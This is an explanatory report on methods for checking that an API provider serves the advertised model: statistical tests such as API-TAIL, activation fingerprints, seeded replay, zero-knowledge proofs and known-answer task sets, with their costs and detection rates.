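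A dishonest gateway could also recognise requests for random digits and send them to the real model. Rewording the request helps only partly, since a simple filter still recognised three of four disguised versions. Hiding the digits inside a line of a made-up device log defeated a filter that checked the answers, and the digits still identified the model. A gateway that detected the purpose of the request could probably still evade the test.

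### API-TAIL: looking for surprising answers

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, October 2026) addresses differences between hosts that are honestly serving the same model. Hosts choose their own temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks tokens. Some also discourage repetition or add a system prompt, usually without documenting it. These choices tend to shift all of a host's answers a little, while a substitute model makes a few answers stand out.

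The customer sends 200 ordinary prompts, then runs the advertised model on each returned answer to see how surprising it is:

Surprise of a token = −ln(probability the advertised model gives it)

Score of an answer = (total surprise − expected surprise) ÷ standard deviation

A token with a probability of 50% has a surprise of 0.69, and one with a probability of 0.1% has a surprise of 6.9. The expected surprise is what the average would be if the advertised model had chosen the tokens itself. API-TAIL finds the temperature at which the 200 scores average roughly zero, which removes most of the shift caused by the host's settings. It then counts the answers that still score above 3.

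To set a limit on suspicious answers, the customer generates answers with the genuine model under 16 to 19 plausible combinations of settings. The limit is high enough to keep the false alarm rate at or below 5% for each combination. For long answers from Qwen3.8-27B, the limit was 5 out of 200, so a sixth suspicious answer triggered an alarm.

The table gives the share of tests that detected a host substituting 10% of its answers. Short answers had at most 30 tokens and long ones at most 400.

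| Advertised model | Substitute | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B from an outside host | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B from its developer | 42% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 4 26B, a mixture-of-experts relative | 89% | 100% |

The false alarm rate was at most 6.9% for each of 26 services that appeared honest. One test required less than $0.16 in API charges and two to eight minutes on a GPU. On short answers, an equality test detected none of the 10% substitutions when it was adjusted to tolerate the same range of honest settings.

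API-TAIL is poor at detecting answers from the previous release of the same model. On long answers from the developer's own platform, it detected Qwen3.6-27B in at most 7% of tests, even when a quarter of the answers came from it. On short answers, it also hardly ever flagged hosts that openly served four-bit weights, so a host that did the same secretly would probably pass. But it flagged a host that openly adds its own system prompt in 79% of tests with short answers and 99% with long ones. The customer needs the weights to calculate the scores, so API-TAIL works only for open-weight models.

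### Why closed models are harder to audit

Only the developer and its approved hosts can run a trusted copy of Claude or GPT-6. A customer who buys access to one of these models from a reseller can still compare the reseller's answers with those from the developer's official API. IRIS and equality tests both work this way because they require only text from the trusted source.

Zhang and colleagues used an equality test as a second check in their audit of shadow APIs. The models that service A sold as GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini gave statistically different answers from OpenAI's own, which supported the fingerprinting results. They warned that passing the test doesn't prove a service is honest, because the test covers only the prompts tried. A customer should collect both sets of answers at about the same time, in case the developer updates the model in between.

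A customer who doubts the developer itself has no independent copy of the model to compare with. The customer can compare this month's answers with last month's, which may reveal a change but can't show that last month's model was the one advertised. Buying the same model through a cloud company gives a second set of answers, but different chips and software could explain any difference.

### Evidence that comes with the answer

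A provider can make an audit much more precise by recording some of the model's intermediate calculations. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the provider stores each answer with a compact fingerprint of the model's activations, the internal numbers it calculates as it processes text. An auditor with the same weights runs the prompt and answer through the model again and checks whether the activations match the fingerprint, allowing for rounding differences.

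The fingerprint takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, so one of the hospital's 120-token summaries would need about one kilobyte, roughly twice as much as the text itself. In the researchers' tests, the method detected every change of model, prompt or precision without a false alarm. Checking the fingerprint is much faster than generating the answer.

A shared seed can achieve something similar without a fingerprint. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of replay that can reveal hidden data in a server's answers. The provider and the auditor agree on the settings and the seed in advance. The method detects four-bit quantisation within about 300 output tokens, or about three of the hospital's summaries.

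If a provider uses a substitute model for only some requests, the auditor also has to replay enough requests to include one of those. If the substitute wrote 10% of the answers, a random sample of 29 answers has a 95% chance of including at least one from it.

Both methods require the auditor to have the weights, so they suit open-weight models. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, objects that a customer of a closed model has neither the weights nor the hidden parts of the prompt. The developer could give both to an auditor that it and the customer trust, but this would create another copy of the weights to protect. A developer could also use these methods to check a cloud company that runs its model.

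### Proving the computation without revealing the weights

Cai and colleagues favour hardware attestation, which requires the provider to cooperate fully and the customer to trust the hardware. In their test with an 8-billion-weight model and 64 simultaneous requests, the necessary hardware protection reduced output by only 3%.

A provider can instead use a zero-knowledge proof to show mathematically which model answered. It first publishes a commitment, a short code that ties the provider to specific weights without revealing them. After answering a request, it produces a proof that the committed weights lead to that answer. The customer's computer can check the proof without seeing the weights. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a provider that used different weights has practically no chance of passing the check.

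These proofs used to be practical only for small models. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype, in November. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, reports that FlashProve can handle Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion weights, and compares it with Solberg's own system, Sable. The table calculates FlashProve's cost from its speed of 111 tokens per second on one H100, at $2.74 an hour. Sable's cost comes from Solberg's estimate of 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request. Both figures count prompt and answer tokens.

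| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model tested | 400 billion weights, 16 billion active | 33 billion weights or fewer |
| Cost of proof per million tokens | About $6.90 | About $15.60 |
| Size of one proof | 18.8 MB | 106 to 477 MiB |
| What it checks | One token by default | Every token in the answer |
| Does it hide the weights? | Yes | No |

A letter and its summary fit into one FlashProve proof, which would cost about 0.7 cents, half of what the hospital pays for the summary from Fable 5.1. But by default, the proof covers only one token and assumes that the model always picks the most likely token. An optional setting checks every token of a stored answer by a looser standard. Proving all 1,000 daily summaries would produce about 19 gigabytes of proofs for half a megabyte of text.

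Sable proves the whole answer, including the random choices and the point where the model stopped. Producing the proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as generating the answer. Because each proof leaks a little information about the computation, about 20,000 proofs would reveal a closed model's weights. Solberg therefore intends the current version for open-weight models.

Both systems also require the provider to run a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, which avoids rounding differences. This version behaves slightly differently from the sixteen-bit model. The most likely token differed at 7% to 9% of positions with FlashProve's version, and at 14% with Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B. On Qwen3 models, scores on two standard benchmarks changed by less than two percentage points.

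Song proposes checking random parts of the ordinary computation instead:

Chance of catching a bad computation = 1 − (1 − share that is bad)^number of samples

If half the computation is wrong, checking ten samples detects it 99.9% of the time. Song uses 315 samples because a dishonest provider could keep generating new proofs until one passed. Even so, a provider could skip almost half the work and still pass with the default settings. Limiting the skipped work to a tenth would take 2,073 samples and make the proof about 6.6 times as expensive. In one test, a proof took 450 seconds of GPU time for a model with 0.6 billion weights, so the method is far from ready for leading models.

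Spot checks take much less computation if the weights don't have to stay secret. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider commits to all the intermediate results and then reveals a randomly chosen path through the model. The commitment takes about 6 milliseconds, while zkLLM, an older system that proves the whole computation, takes 388 seconds for Llama 2 7B. Each check gives weaker assurance than a full proof. It also reveals some of the weights, so hosts of open models can use this method but providers of closed models can't.

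### What a customer with a small budget can do

Customers of an open-weight host have the best options for checking. A gateway customer should first choose one host and one precision in the request settings, since otherwise the answers may come from several companies. For a model that fits on one GPU, an API-TAIL test costs about 50 cents in GPU time and API charges, with the GPU priced at $2.74 an hour. Most of the work is generating the trusted answers at the start, and the customer can reuse those until the model changes.

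One alarm isn't enough to accuse a host. With a false-alarm rate of 6.9%, an honest host tested every week would fail three or four times a year, but it would fail both tests in any given consecutive pair only about 0.5% of the time. Repeating the test also helps catch substitutions that a single test would miss. If each test has a 69% chance of detecting a cheating host, three tests have a 97% chance of detecting it at least once.

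A customer who needs a closed model can avoid most of the problem by buying access from the developer or an approved cloud company. Checking the shadow APIs properly costs much more than their discounts save, and even a careful comparison with the official API can miss a reseller that substitutes another model for only one request in ten.

For the developer's own service, the most useful check is a private set of tasks with known answers. The hospital could take 200 old letters, remove the patients' names and list the medicines and doses that each summary must include. Running them through Fable 5.1 would cost about $2.80, and a program could mark the results. If the model normally made a mistake in 2% of letters, the hospital would expect about four errors. Twelve would be a clear warning, though six could easily be due to chance. The test can't show whether a cheaper model or a software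 fault caused the errors, but the hospital needs to know about either.

The hospital should send these letters from its normal account, mixed in with its ordinary requests, so that the provider can't easily treat them differently. It should also keep the answers, dates and request numbers, which it would need to claim a refund.
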